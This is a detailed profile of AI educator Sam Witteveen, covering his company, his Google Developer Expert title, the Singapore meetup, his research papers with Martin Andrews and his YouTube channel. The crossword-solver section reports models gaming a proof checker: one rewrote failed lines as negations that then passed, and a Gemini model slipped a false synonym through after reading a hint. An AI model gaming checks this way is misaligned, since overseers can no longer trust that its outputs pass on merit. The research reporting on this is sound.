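# Sam Witteveen, co-founder of Red Dragon AI and Google Developer Expert

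## Red Dragon AI, the Google Developer Expert title and the Singapore meetup

Sam Witteveen, co-founder and chief executive of Red Dragon AI, is a Singapore-based entrepreneur who teaches software developers to build with artificial intelligence. Developers know him mostly through his YouTube channel, a podcast he co-hosts for the news outlet VentureBeat, and a machine learning meetup in Singapore that he has helped run since about 2017. He also writes research papers with his colleague Martin Andrews.

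Most of Witteveen's recent teaching is about large language models (LLMs), which are neural networks that learn to predict text and can then answer questions, write code and do other language tasks. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples so that it does a particular task better. An agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of steps, often using tools. Many developers build agents with LangChain, an open-source framework released in October 2022 that connects language models to data and tools. Before LLMs became dominant in the field, Witteveen taught TensorFlow, Google's open-source library for building and training neural networks. Google gives the title Google Developer Expert (GDE) to people outside the company for technical skill and for teaching other developers.

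Much of the published information about Witteveen's career comes from conference speaker biographies, which speakers usually supply themselves. A typical example is *Sam Witteveen* on Sessionize, a site that hosts speakers' profiles and disclaims responsibility for the accuracy of what speakers provide. The profile describes him as chief executive and co-founder of Red Dragon AI, a Google Developer Expert for machine learning and a mentor in Google's startup accelerators, with "extensive experience in AI, startups and mobile applications". It also lists talks at AI Day Asia, TensorFlow World and Google events in Korea, San Francisco and New York.

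Google Cloud's *Sam Witteveen*, his speaker page for a Google conference, adds that he became a GDE in 2017 and is a "serial entrepreneur". The page is decent evidence for the GDE title because Google appoints the experts itself. It is much weaker evidence for the phrase "global pioneer in the field of artificial intelligence", which is publicity.

O'Reilly's *Sam Witteveen* (2019), from the programme of a conference the technology publisher ran that October, lists a 40-minute session by Witteveen on 30 October. He was to show how to convert an existing deep learning project to run quickly on tensor processing units (TPUs), Google's specialised AI chips.

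### Red Dragon AI and its founders

The public record on the company is thin. The biographies give no founding date, headcount, product or named client.

The earliest firm date for Red Dragon AI is 29 November 2017, when SGInnovate (2017), a Singapore government-owned company that supports technology startups, announced its strategy for the following year and named Red Dragon AI as one of its partners. The others included IBM, NVIDIA and GIC, which manages Singapore's foreign reserves. Red Dragon AI was already operating by then, because Witteveen commented in the announcement on what he had learned from teaching its Deep Learning Developer Course. It is unclear how much older the company is.

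SGInnovate wanted Red Dragon AI to provide training. OpenGov Asia (2017) reported that the company would run advanced courses in which students applied TensorFlow, Keras and PyTorch, the standard software, to images, language and time series. At least 100 students were to take part over the next year. Red Dragon AI would also hold several meetups with SGInnovate, with a target of more than 1,000 participants. These figures were plans, and the announcement came too early to include actual attendance.

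According to a later SGInnovate course listing, the opening module was a two-day workshop for developers and data scientists. On the first day, participants learned the basic mathematics of neural networks, built one, and then moved on to image recognition and transfer learning, which means reusing a network that someone else has already trained. The second day covered language, computer vision and structured data, with two "project clinics" in between. Participants then had two weeks to finish 9.5 hours of online study and a project of their own. To pass, they needed an average above 75% on the online tests and had to present the project. The workshop qualified for CITREP+, a public subsidy for technology training, so the Singapore government supported it through both SGInnovate and the fee subsidy.

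SGInnovate (2020) still listed Red Dragon AI among its training partners in a factsheet from autumn 2020, alongside ST Engineering.

Training is therefore the only line of business that outside documents establish. Google Cloud's page instead emphasizes research into agents and LLMs, and the papers with Andrews support that description. The company may well also do consulting or build products for clients, but the biographies don't name any.

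Witteveen's earlier ventures are even harder to verify. SGInnovate gives the fullest account, in one sentence of a promotional course listing. It says he used machine learning "in building multiple tech start-ups", including a provider of children's educational apps with over 4 million users worldwide. The listing doesn't name the provider or give a source for the figure, and it leaves unclear whether he founded the startups or only helped build them. Several biographies say he worked on mobile apps before Red Dragon AI, which is plausible.

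Two sources name Martin Andrews as a co-founder of Red Dragon AI alongside Witteveen. Andrews has a doctorate in machine learning and worked in finance in London and New York before turning to AI full-time in Singapore. WorkSmart Asia's *Need help with emerging technologies* (2017), a blog report of SGInnovate's announcement, refers to "Red Dragon AI's co-founders Witteveen and Dr Martin Andrews". SGInnovate's course listing also identifies each man as one of the co-founders in his biography. Their joint papers show only that both men worked at the company.

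Two details count slightly against Andrews having co-founded the company. Sessionize's *Martin Andrews* lists him as "Head of AI at Red Dragon AI" and doesn't mention him founding it. O'Reilly's programme and the 2017 announcement, beneath Witteveen's own quotation, both list Witteveen simply as "Founder". Neither detail contradicts the co-founder account, because "Head of AI" describes a job and one of two founders can call himself a founder. A more serious limit is that both statements naming Andrews as co-founder trace back to SGInnovate, a business partner that probably took its wording from the company, so they amount to one good source. Still, SGInnovate worked with both men for years and there is no rival account of who started the company, so Andrews was very probably the other co-founder. A company registration record could settle the matter.

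### The Google Developer Expert title

The Google Developer Expert (GDE) title is not a job at Google, although O'Reilly's programme could give that impression by calling Witteveen "a developer expert for machine learning at Google". Google says on the expert programme's current page that GDEs "are not Google employees, but independent professionals". On an older version of the page, Google also stated that experts are not affiliated with the company and do not offer services on its behalf, and it declined any liability for what they sell.

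An existing GDE or a Google employee first has to refer the candidate. Google's *GDE Program Application Guide* then sets out three steps. The candidate fills in a form about their experience and contributions to the developer community, ideally covering at least two years. A current GDE then interviews them about their motivation and expertise, and a Google employee holds a "product interview", mostly on technical knowledge. Google looks for people who give talks, write tutorials, run workshops or contribute to open-source software. According to the guide, people who have mainly organised events may not be eligible.

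In return, experts get a badge and an entry in Google's directory, early access to some products, contact with the teams that make them, invitations to Google events and help with travel to conferences. The title lasts one year, and Google may extend it.

The guide is undated, so it may not describe the 2017 procedure exactly. Machine learning was a new category then, but the programme itself was older. *Strengthening Google Developer Experts community with Google Cloud Champion Innovators* (Percy and Mandel, 2025) describes the programme as more than 12 years old, which dates its start to about 2013.

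Two sources from late 2017 support the year given for Witteveen's appointment as a Google Developer Expert (GDE). Meetup's *TensorFlow and Deep Learning*, the listing for an introductory evening in Singapore, gives both Witteveen and Andrews the title "Google Developer Expert for Machine Learning". The listing is undated, but Witteveen was to teach the "newly released" TensorFlow 1.4, which came out in November 2017, and the organisers were looking for speakers for "next year", which places the evening in the last weeks of 2017. WorkSmart Asia's report from November 2017 also describes both men as GDEs. The month of the appointment is unknown.

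SGInnovate's course listing includes the two men among the first 12 GDEs for machine learning in the world, while the 2017 announcement lists them as two of 15. Both numbers can be right if Google appointed a first batch of 12 and had added three more by November. Either way, Witteveen was an early member of a small group. The full programme, which covers all of Google's technologies, later grew to more than 1,000 people.

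The title lapses unless Google extends it, so its appearance on his more recent Google Cloud page matters more than the 2017 appointment. Google has evidently continued to consider him active enough to keep. The title certifies that he knows the technology and explains it to others, but it does not measure research achievement or Red Dragon AI's business performance.

The Google Developer Expert title also ties him to a company whose products he teaches. Google gives its experts early access, sometimes pays for their travel, and usually provides the venue for his meetup. This doesn't make him a spokesman, and an expert with early access can often explain a product sooner and better than someone without it. But the connection is relevant when he compares a Google model with a competitor's.

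An undated Google list names Witteveen among nearly fifty mentors for its Google for Startups Accelerator, most of them investors, founders and Google staff working in Asia and the Pacific. Accelerators give groups of young companies a few months of advice and contacts, and these mentors advised on anything from engineering and product design to finding customers. On Sessionize, Witteveen describes himself as "a key mentor" in both the Asia-Pacific and North America. Google's list supports the Asia-Pacific role, but his own profile is the only source for the North American role and the word "key".

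### From TensorFlow and Deep Learning to Machine Learning Singapore

The meetup began as TensorFlow and Deep Learning Singapore. WorkSmart Asia credits Witteveen and Andrews with starting it and reports that it became the country's biggest active data science community in under a year. Since the meetup was less than a year old in November 2017, it must have started around the beginning of that year.

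So many newcomers joined the meetup after its early sessions that the organisers began repeating them. The TensorFlow 1.4 evening was the first of these "Replay Sessions". Witteveen went through the parts of a model and how to make it run on faster hardware. Andrews then showed how to adapt an image-recognition network that others had trained "at great expense", without needing a huge dataset or special equipment. Some evenings were more advanced. The Meetup listing for another early session has three talks on making deep learning run faster, including one by Andrews on getting graphics chips to do arithmetic with 16-bit numbers, which take up half the memory of the usual 32-bit ones.

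The session of 6 March 2018 is a good example of the early format. SGInnovate hosted it at its offices on Carpenter Street (SGInnovate, 2018). The subject was convolutional neural networks (CNNs), then the standard tool for recognising images. A CNN passes small filters across a picture. Each filter responds to a local pattern such as an edge, and later layers combine these patterns into larger shapes. Andrews had 40 minutes to explain how the components work and how the main types of CNN differ. He also planned to show that the same method can classify speech and other sounds once the audio is converted into an image.

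Witteveen followed with 50 minutes on building such networks in TensorFlow. He covered convolution layers, which hold the filters; pooling layers, which shrink the picture while keeping the strongest responses; and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training so that it does not depend on only a few of them. He then combined three of TensorFlow's programming interfaces in one pipeline, using Keras to define the layers, Datasets to feed in the images and Estimators to manage the training. The pipeline would run on an ordinary processor or a graphics chip.

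Eight years later the format was similar, but the topics had changed. Meetup lists a session at Google's developer space on Pasir Panjang Road titled "Looped Transformers, Jev & World Models". Doors again opened at 6:45pm, and the talks were to run until about nine, half an hour later than in 2018. Andrews was to speak on looped transformers, a variant of the neural-network design behind LLMs that sends data through the same layers repeatedly. He argued that this older line of research might be resurfacing in the most advanced models. Witteveen's shorter talk introduced Jev, a model that returns quick verdicts on questions about a text without the cost of running a full LLM, and explained how developers could use it in applications. A third speaker, Tobe Freeman, asked whether small language models can serve as world models, which predict how a situation will develop.

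The listing for that evening is undated, but its page showed 78 past events, up from 75 when the group was advertising a session with Google DeepMind. The description of that session mentions an April meeting and Meta's 2026 acquisition of the startup Manus AI. The looped-transformer evening therefore took place some time after April 2026, probably in the second half of the year. This fits Andrews's Sessionize profile, which lists him speaking about a home-made version of Jev at developer festivals in Singapore and Bangkok in November 2026.

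In 2018 the audience learned to build a network layer by layer. By 2026 much of the interest was in models other people had built and how to use them. The two men's roles changed less. Andrews tended to explain how a technique worked, and Witteveen how to make something with it. The split was never strict, and Andrews's talk on reusing trained networks was as practical as any of Witteveen's.

A session in April 2025 followed the same division (Meetup, 2025). Andrews spoke on research into models that reason without putting each step into words. Witteveen reported on Google's Cloud Next conference in Las Vegas, including its new kit for building agents and a protocol that lets agents from different makers communicate.

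By then the group had a new name, Machine Learning Singapore. It was still called TensorFlow and Deep Learning in Witteveen's October 2019 biography, so the name changed between those dates. It is the same group, since the page at the old TensorFlow address now carries Machine Learning Singapore's description and events. The description still mentions TensorFlow as one of three software libraries, along with PyTorch and JAX.

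That April 2025 listing is also the clearest evidence of who runs the group, because it names the hosts as "Sam W. and Martin A." Each man's biography separately describes him as a co-organiser. Andrews seems to handle more of the practical side. Would-be speakers are told to introduce themselves to "Martin", and Machine Learning Singapore's *MLSG : LLMs in production*, the page for a session at the offices of the internet company Rakuten, gives his Red Dragon AI address for volunteers to write to. Witteveen was not on the programme that night or at the session with Google DeepMind, so the meetup can run without him on stage.

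The Singapore meetup had close to 2,000 members in November 2017. Andrews (2018) put the number at over 3,000 in *Building, growing and sustaining ML communities*, a talk at a workshop of the NeurIPS machine learning conference. By 2026, Meetup listed 7,454. After rapid early growth, the group grew by an average of roughly 550 members a year from 2018 to 2026.

Those members are people who once joined an online group, and many may never have attended a meeting or may have since left Singapore. The lists for single events are far smaller, with 193 people for the looped-transformer session, 240 for the one with Google DeepMind and 222 for the evening at Rakuten. Each is about 3% of the membership, and some of the people listed may not have attended. The organisers call theirs the largest AI group in Singapore, which may be true, but they offer no comparison with other groups. If the event counter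 is complete, the group has held 78 events since 2017, or about eight a year, so the meetings have not been strictly monthly. Still, a couple of hundred sign-ups for a weekday evening of technical talks is a lot for a volunteer meetup nearly a decade after it began.

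## Research papers with Martin Andrews

Witteveen and Andrews have written at least 13 research papers together. Csauthors.net, an index of computer science authors, lists 12 from 2019 to 2025, and their own references include a 2025 workshop paper that the index lacks. Most are short, and several have a third author from Red Dragon AI.

Three of the papers share a design in which a language model proposes many candidates and a separate check selects among them. This suits a small company because a modest model can generate candidates with little compute and the check can catch some of its mistakes, though how well the design works depends on the check.

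### Paraphrasing with GPT-2

In 2019, the best-known text generator was OpenAI's GPT-2, which continued whatever text it received but did not reliably follow instructions, such as a request to reword a paragraph. Witteveen and Andrews fine-tuned it to reword sentences, using pairs of sentences with the same meaning. According to their paper's abstract in the ACL Anthology, the online archive of computational linguistics papers, the method also worked on whole paragraphs without splitting them up.

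GPT-2 produced several rewrites of each text, of uneven quality, and a filter scored each one against the original in two ways. The first used sentence embeddings, which represent a sentence's meaning as a list of numbers. A similarity near 1 suggests that two sentences mean nearly the same thing. The second, ROUGE-L, measures the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order, even with other words in between. A high score means the model mostly copied. The filter kept rewrites that stayed close in meaning and discarded those that shared too much of the original wording.

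The weakness is that the evaluation also relies on automatic scores. Two sentences can have very similar embeddings even when one is missing a "not" or has a different name, which a human reader would notice at once. The paper is now mainly of historical interest because any current chatbot can paraphrase on request.

### Cryptic crosswords

A cryptic crossword clue offers a much stricter check. Each clue contains a definition of the answer and wordplay that spells it out. If the definition and the wordplay lead to the same word, the solver can be confident in it without using the rest of the grid.

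Andrews and Witteveen's *A Reasoning-Based Approach to Cryptic Crossword Clue Solving* (2025) gives the example "Wader woman has on (5)". The definition is "wader", a bird that feeds in shallow water. In the wordplay, "woman has on", HER for the woman is followed by ON to make HERON. EGRET is also a five-letter wader, and it was their model's most frequent answer, but the model could not produce a valid explanation for it. One attempt had EG meaning "woman has" and RET meaning "on". Another put HER on top of REG, with REG as another word for "on".

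Their system tries to automate that judgement in four steps:

1. A version of Gemma 2, a small open model from Google, proposes 20 answers. Andrews and Witteveen had fine-tuned it on about 470,000 newspaper clues.
2. For each different answer, a second copy of Gemma writes 10 explanations of the wordplay. It had learned from about 16,800 explanations that crossword enthusiasts had posted online.
3. Another model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, translates each explanation into a short program in the language Python. Every line states something that must be true, for example that HER can stand for "woman" or that HER and ON join to make HERON.
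4. A checker tests the program line by line. It looks up abbreviations and synonyms in reference lists, and asks a language model about synonyms that the lists lack. When a line fails, the checker returns a hint, such as that RA abbreviates "artist" but not "an artist", and the translator can try again up to twice.

If every line passes, the system treats the answer as proved. If no answer passes, it uses the one Gemma generated most often. If the right answer is not among the original 20, later steps cannot recover it.

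Andrews and Witteveen tested the system on clues from *The Times* and *The Telegraph*, without crossing letters. They compared it with GPT-4o, a much larger OpenAI model, which received five worked examples. The table gives the share of clues each system solved in the validation and test sets.

| System | Clues in each set | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Gemma, first answer | 1,000 | 21.7% | 15.9% |
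| Fine-tuned Gemma, most frequent of 20 answers | 1,000 | 26.6% | 25.5% |
| Full system with Gemini as translator | 200 | 28.0% | 32.5% |
| Full system with only Gemma models | 200 | 26.0% | 29.0% |
| GPT-4o | 1,000 | 29.8% | 27.6% |

Andrews and Witteveen's system solved 32.5% of the test clues, against 27.6% for GPT-4o. Gemini alone solved only 6.5%, so it accounts for little of the result. The 4.9-point lead over GPT-4o is uncertain, because with 200 clues the standard error is about 3.3 percentage points. Andrews and Witteveen's own statistical comparison gave a 92% probability that their system was really better. On the validation set, GPT-4o was ahead by 1.8 points. They found its score there surprisingly strong and pointed out that its training data is unknown, so it may have seen some of the clues before.

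They also left out OpenAI's o1 models, which reason at length before answering, partly because of cost and partly because they think closed systems have limited research value. So the system was probably about as good as GPT-4o, but the paper can't show that the system beat the best solver then available. Matching GPT-4o was still an achievement for models small enough to run on one graphics card. Computing for the whole project cost less than $150.

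#### How much the checker contributed

The table shows that simply taking Gemma's most frequent answer instead of its first one added almost ten points on the test set. It is harder to tell how much the checker adds to that.

In *Proving that Cryptic Crossword Clue Answers are Correct* (2024), Andrews and Witteveen tested an earlier version of the checker on 100 clues, giving it the right answer and a near miss for each. Depending on the translator model and the scoring method, the right answer was easier to prove for 38% to 42% of the clues and the near miss for 3% to 6%. The rest were draws. Correct answers clearly did better, but Andrews and Witteveen expected the checker to become less accurate with many candidates, because each wrong answer is another chance for a false proof.

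Later evidence supports that worry. In *DARMOK*, a University of Texas at Austin paper about a competing crossword solver, Chatterjee (2026) examined the code that Andrews and Witteveen had released. According to notes in one of their scripts, the checker alone solved 14.0% of the 200 validation clues, while taking the most frequent answer solved 28.0%. The 14.0% figure is harsh because it counts every clue without a proof as a failure. The combined system's score is more telling. It was also 28.0%, which means the checker replaced as many right answers with wrong ones as it corrected.

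The checker may have done better on the test set. Chatterjee reports a rise from 25.5% to 32.5% there, but the lower figure appears to come from the larger sample of 1,000 clues, so the two are not directly comparable. Andrews and Witteveen showed that the checker beats ranking answers by the probability the model assigns them, and concluded that a "dumb ranker" could not replace it. But counting votes, which is also a dumb ranker, did just as well as the checker on the validation clues.

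The checker also has gaps. A program can pass if it contains conditions that skip the tests, or lines that are each true but don't connect into an argument. Sometimes, after a hint that a statement had failed, the translator rewrote the line to assert that the statement was false, which then passed. Andrews and Witteveen thought such cases were rare because the translator was not learning from its results. They warned that a model trained with rewards for passing the checker would almost certainly learn to exploit the gaps.

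A stronger model may start to do this without training. Chatterjee tried the checker with a newer Gemini model and the clue "Soldiers occupy a position around river", whose answer is EBRO. The model was trying to justify ERNE, a different river. The checker rejected NE as an abbreviation of "position", and its hint mentioned that NE stands for "north-east". The model then used "north-east" in its next attempt, and the checker accepted the line even though those words aren't in the clue. The proof later failed for another reason, but the trial shows how a model can learn from a helpful hint to fool the checker. This was one of only five trials, too few to give an error rate. All five failed, including two with correct answers.

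#### Crossword solving in 2026

In 2024 Andrews and Witteveen wrote that AI crossword solvers offered experts little more than "comic relief". On 10 October 2026 Chatterjee's system, Darmok, solved all 210 clues in the seven puzzles at the *Times* Crossword Championship in London and was faster than every human competitor in every round. It finished the final in 6 minutes 52 seconds, while the human champion took 10 minutes 5 seconds. Afterwards, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved each of the seven puzzles three times without an error, working alone from a single prompt.

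Results on single clues are easier to compare with the 2025 paper than results on whole puzzles, which are easier in one respect because each answer supplies letters for others. When Darmok's models attempted 463 *Times* clues without crossing letters, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved about 71% and Claude Fable 5 about 80%, counting time-outs as failures. The clues differ from those in the 2025 paper, but the gap between the results is too large for that to matter much.

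Darmok still generates candidates and selects among them, but it uses crossing letters and agreement between different models instead of Python proofs. Both checks are harder for a single model to pass with a plausible argument for a wrong answer.

### GPU Kernel Scientist

A GPU kernel is a small program that runs on a graphics processor, the type of chip that does most AI computing. It splits a calculation, such as multiplying two large tables of numbers, into thousands of parts that run in parallel. Two kernels can give the same result at very different speeds, depending on how they move data and use the chip's special circuits, and writing fast ones is a specialist job.

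In *GPU Kernel Scientist*, Andrews and Witteveen (2025) set out to compete in a kernel-writing contest run by the chipmaker AMD without becoming GPU experts. The kernels were for AMD's MI300 chip, which has much less documentation and sample code than Nvidia's chips. They had no MI300 and no profiler, a tool that shows where a program spends its time. They could only submit a kernel to the contest's website, which tested it and returned its running times.

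Their system is a loop of three stages, each a Gemini model with different instructions. The selector looks at the earlier kernels and their times and picks two, one to modify and one for comparison. The experiment designer lists ten possible directions and turns them into five plans, with an estimate of how much time each might save. Three plans go forward: the most innovative, the one with the highest possible gain and the one with the highest guaranteed gain. The code writer produces a new kernel for each. The new timings are added to the earlier results, and the loop repeats.

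Improvements to a kernel can be measured directly, by timing it and checking that its results are correct. The checks on paraphrases and crossword proofs are less reliable, because a paraphrase can score well and still be wrong, and a proof can pass on a false synonym. The reason for a speedup can't be read from the timings, so the models had to infer it from successive experiments. Andrews and Witteveen also submitted kernels one at a time, out of courtesy to the organisers, which slowed the search.

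The final kernel took about 450 microseconds on average across 18 input sizes. The contest's reference version, written with the PyTorch library, took about 850, and the human winner's took 105.

Access to a real MI300 may explain part of that gap, since the top eight contestants had it. Andrews and Witteveen did not know how well the best entrant without one had done, which would have been the fairer comparison. Some of the speed-up over the reference version may come from lower precision, because the reference used 16-bit arithmetic while the system was given a starting kernel built around the chip's lower-precision circuits.

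The results table lists the entry as "LLM-only", but although the models supplied the technical ideas, people worked with them through a long initial phase of debugging to get that starting kernel running. After that, the models made all the decisions about the code. The paper doesn't test simpler alternatives, such as repeatedly asking one model for a faster kernel, so it shows that the loop worked but not that all three stages were necessary. Models have improved greatly since the Gemini 2.5 versions used here, so the 2025 timings are a poor guide to what such a loop could do now.

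### The other papers

Much of the earlier work aims to make small models more capable. In *Transformer to CNN*, Chia, Witteveen and Andrews (2019) trained a small network to imitate a large language model at sorting texts into categories. The small network was about as accurate, ran 300 times faster and had 39 times fewer parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). In another 2019 paper, Andrews and Witteveen enabled a small model to answer factual questions by looking up facts in outside text instead of memorising them.

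In *Scene Graph Parsing by Attention Graph* (2019), Andrews, Chia and Witteveen trained a model to turn image descriptions into diagrams of objects, their qualities and the relations between them. After about six hours of training on one graphics card, the model scored 52.2% for agreement with human-made diagrams, compared with 49.7% for the best earlier method. They also found that many of the human-made diagrams left out relations stated in the descriptions, so no method could have come near 100%.

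Red Dragon AI also entered TextGraphs, a yearly competition to find the facts that explain the answer to a school science question. Its teams came third in 2019 and second in 2021, according to abstracts in the ACL Anthology. In 2020 its system would have come third, but the team missed the deadline. These placings are useful evidence because other people set the task and many rivals worked with the same data.

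Unlike their other papers, *Investigating Prompt Engineering in Diffusion Models* (2022) is about image generators. Witteveen and Andrews made more than 15,000 pictures with Stable Diffusion, an open model that generates images from text descriptions. They kept the random starting point fixed and changed a few words at a time, so that any difference in the picture came from the wording. Descriptive words changed the image least. On their main measure of similarity to the original picture, these averaged 0.66, compared with 0.51 for added nouns and 0.47 for artists' names. On a second measure, nouns and artists' names scored about the same. Repeating a word, a popular trick at the time, often had no effect. They advised beginning with a plain statement of the subject, keeping a record of good starting points, and adding style afterwards.

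### Venues, credit and Google's support

The crossword paper appeared in the strongest venue of the group, the main proceedings of the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's leading conferences. Its 2024 forerunner and *GPU Kernel Scientist* were workshop papers. Workshops are smaller meetings attached to a conference, and they usually have a lower bar and welcome early results. The study of image generators is marked as a preprint under review, and csauthors.net lists no later venue for it.

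Witteveen's papers at EMNLP and NAACL, two of the main conferences on language processing, appeared only in workshops, though Google Cloud's speaker page describes his work as "featured at premier conferences including NeurIPS, EMNLP, and NAACL". The ACL Anthology, which holds the proceedings of both conferences, has five of his papers from 2019 to 2021, all in workshop volumes. The paraphrasing paper, for example, appeared in a workshop at EMNLP 2019, and the 2021 TextGraphs paper in a workshop at NAACL.

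The NeurIPS claim is harder to confirm. Csauthors.net lists nothing by him in the NeurIPS proceedings. *Transformer to CNN* is labelled a workshop paper but doesn't name the workshop. The scene-graph paper names no venue, but one of its references was accessed on 1 November 2018, a month before that year's NeurIPS. A NeurIPS workshop is therefore the most likely basis for the claim. The profile doesn't mention ICML, the only conference where he has a paper in the main programme.

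Witteveen is listed first on the paraphrasing and image papers, and Andrews on the crossword and kernel papers, but the order of names does not show who did what. The collection of crossword explanations used for training is credited to Andrews alone. This is a firmer clue to how they divided the work, though it does not show who designed the solver or ran the tests.

Google supported much of this research. Witteveen and Andrews thanked its developer programmes team for computing credits in 2022, and the 2024 crossword paper, its 2025 successor and the kernel paper all acknowledge access to Gemini models and to graphics processors on Google's cloud. This support probably helps explain why the systems rely mainly on Google's models. It gives little reason to doubt the scores, since a crossword answer is either right or wrong and AMD's contest platform timed the kernels. The choice of rival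 models for comparison is more open to influence, and cost was one reason the crossword paper left out OpenAI's strongest models.

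## The YouTube channel and the VentureBeat podcast

Witteveen's largest audience is on YouTube. Google Cloud's speaker page lists over 115,000 subscribers for his channel in 2026, about 15 times the membership of the Singapore meetup. He probably supplied the number, but it is easy to check because YouTube shows subscriber counts publicly. The subscriber count is a poor guide to how many people watch any one video.

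Witteveen's biographies don't include the date he opened his YouTube account or the date he started publishing regularly, and the two could be years apart. The earliest videos that can be roughly dated are his LangChain tutorials. The third video in that playlist covers OpenAI's 1 March 2023 announcement of the ChatGPT API, which lets developers use the model behind ChatGPT in their own programs. The series was therefore probably under way by about then. He may well have posted earlier videos on TensorFlow or other topics.

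### The LangChain tutorials

LangChain's developers recommended the playlist in their documentation. On 21 September 2023, *Tutorials* (2023) listed 43 of Witteveen's videos, ten of them new since the previous update. The next-longest series on the page, by Greg Kamradt, had 24. If Witteveen started around March, he averaged more than one LangChain tutorial a week.

Deepgram, which sells speech-recognition software to developers, put him among its top five YouTubers for learning LangChain and called his channel "easily the most comprehensive" of them. The article is undated but probably from the middle of 2023, because Deepgram counted 33 videos, the number on LangChain's page before the ten additions. The article praises all five channels, so its praise is less informative than its description of how he taught.

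Witteveen worked through a Python notebook on screen. A notebook combines code, explanations and results, and viewers can run and change the code one piece at a time to see what happens. He linked to it below the video, explained concepts as they came up and sometimes showed passages from research papers. According to Deepgram, he also showed many examples of applications getting things wrong as well as right, and answered questions in the comments. The wrong answers matter because an LLM demonstration can look finished after one good reply.

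He later collected the code in one repository. According to ecosyste.ms' *langchain-tutorials*, an entry in a public index of open-source software, he created the repository on 13 June 2023 and last changed it on 1 July 2024. By March 2025, 1,475 people had bookmarked it and other accounts held 389 copies, though some of the people who copied it may never have run the code.

The first tutorials covered basics such as writing reusable prompts and giving a chatbot memory of the conversation. Witteveen soon moved on to techniques from recent research. One video was about program-aided language models, which write a short Python program that the computer runs to calculate the answer. The crossword solver that he and Andrews later built also had a model turn its reasoning into Python. Other videos covered BabyAGI, an early agent that created its own task list, and ReAct, a method in which a model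 alternates between reasoning and using tools.

#### A retrieval tutorial

Several of the videos were about retrieval, which lets a language model answer questions about documents it did not see in training, such as a company's manuals. "LangChain Retrieval QA Over Multiple Files with ChromaDB" is one of them. His notebook may differ in its details, but a program of this kind normally works as follows:

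1. The program splits the files into short passages.
2. A model turns each passage into an embedding, the device Witteveen and Andrews had used in 2019 to compare paraphrases.
3. ChromaDB, a database designed for embeddings, stores them alongside the text.
4. When a user asks a question, the program makes an embedding of it too and looks for the passages with the closest match.
5. The program puts those passages and the question into one prompt, and the language model writes an answer.

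LangChain had ready-made code for each step, so the whole program could fit in a short notebook. The program could also go wrong at almost every step. The passage that most resembles the question may not contain the answer, or the program may have split a rule and its exception into separate passages, and the model often writes a confident answer anyway.

Judging by their titles, the next two retrieval videos replaced parts of the program with free alternatives. In the first, Witteveen used Instructor, an open embedding model, on PDF files. In the second, whose title ends "No OpenAI!!!", he also ran the language model on his own hardware. He later returned to the same task with Meta's Llama 2. Viewers who followed the videos in order could see which parts of an application depended on a paid service and try doing without it. Running everything locally also lets a company keep confidential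 documents on its own machines.

### The channel in 2026

Much of the channel now covers new releases. In June 2026 Anthropic opened Claude Fable 5 to the public. Fortune (2026) reported that the company had tightly controlled models of this class, known as Mythos, because of their skill at hacking, but was now confident enough in its safeguards to release one more widely. Anthropic says Fable 5 and the more restricted Mythos 5 are the same underlying model.

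Witteveen published a video within two days. Its description and chapter list appear in digifella's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 LLMs* (2026), an entry on a website of machine-made video summaries. The video runs about 13 minutes. He spent a little over two minutes on benchmark results, about five on who could use the model, what it cost, its safety limits, how long Anthropic would keep users' data, and changes to subscriptions, and then about four trying the model out.

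The last part of that trial was a "Biology Trigger Test". Under the video, he linked to Anthropic's help page on why Claude sometimes switches to another model mid-conversation, so he was probably checking whether a biology question would set off the safeguards. That is useful to developers because their applications may behave differently if the model changes.

digifella's list of his videos from April to June 2026 has about 13 other subjects besides a conversation at Google's developer conference, if the Fable video is counted among them. They include speech recognition from IBM and Nvidia, small vision models that run on a phone or laptop, a robotics model and tools for running agents securely. The list is one website's selection, so it may not be representative of the channel.

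Witteveen still shares tutorials, and under the Fable video he links to a newer code repository called "llm-tutorials", without LangChain in the name. He also invites viewers interested in building LLM agents to fill in a form. He doesn't say in the description what he offers them, but the form could bring in students or clients for Red Dragon AI.

### His stated views and his Google ties

Witteveen gives mostly practical assessments, and his few recorded opinions on the wider direction of AI come from other people's descriptions. In May 2026 he discussed Google's announcements on another YouTube channel, Prompt Engineering. According to the host's description, reproduced in digifella's *Google I/O AI Strategy* (2026), Witteveen thinks the era of "bigger models" is ending and "products are now where the action ...". In the video's title, the host claims that intelligence is getting more expensive,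 but this may not be Witteveen's own wording.

The remark about products is plausible as a comment on where companies can still stand out, but less convincing as a forecast that new models will matter less. Witteveen reviewed another new model within weeks of the remark.

VentureBeat quotes him in its notes for a March 2026 podcast episode: "AGI is agentic, and we're well along that continuum now." AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. He seems to mean that it will come gradually, through systems that carry out tasks as well as answer questions.

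None of these descriptions states Witteveen's position on AI safety, access to powerful models or regulation. The 2023 playlist includes a tutorial on Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of having a model criticise and revise its answers according to written principles, but teaching a technique doesn't mean he endorses a policy. Even if the biology test showed that a safeguard gets in the way, that wouldn't mean he wants Anthropic to remove it.

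It is also unclear how consistently he tells viewers about his Google Developer Expert title when he reviews Google's products. He does not hide the title, which is prominent in his speaker biographies. However, the Prompt Engineering description doesn't mention it, even though the two men were at Google's conference discussing its products. The host wrote that description, and Witteveen may have mentioned the title on camera. There is no public information about whether Google paid for his trip.

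His choice of subjects shows little sign that he favours Google. On digifella's list, at least four videos are about Nvidia's products and only two are about Google's, the Gemma 4 models and the design tool Stitch. The list gives only titles, so it can't show whether he favours Google in what he says about the products.

### Beyond the Pilot

VentureBeat launched the podcast *Beyond the Pilot: Enterprise AI in Action* on 19 November 2025, with Witteveen and the outlet's founder, Matt Marshall, as hosts. The podcast is for a different audience than his YouTube channel, namely managers and lead engineers who have to turn an AI experiment into a working system. The first guest was Ryan Nystrom of the software company Notion, and VentureBeat promised others from LinkedIn, Booking.com and JPMorgan.

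A new episode of VentureBeat's podcast *Beyond The Pilot* came out every two weeks from February to April 2026. The show's Apple Podcasts page lists Witteveen under VentureBeat, with no mention of Red Dragon AI. It is unclear whether VentureBeat employs him or pays him per episode.

Guests usually describe their own company's system and supply most of the figures. In February, for example, two Mastercard executives discussed detecting fraud in 160 billion transactions a year, with at most 50 milliseconds to score each one. Engineers can learn a lot from such details, which are hard to get elsewhere. But executives have good reason to pick successes to talk about, and the show's notes cite no outside checks.

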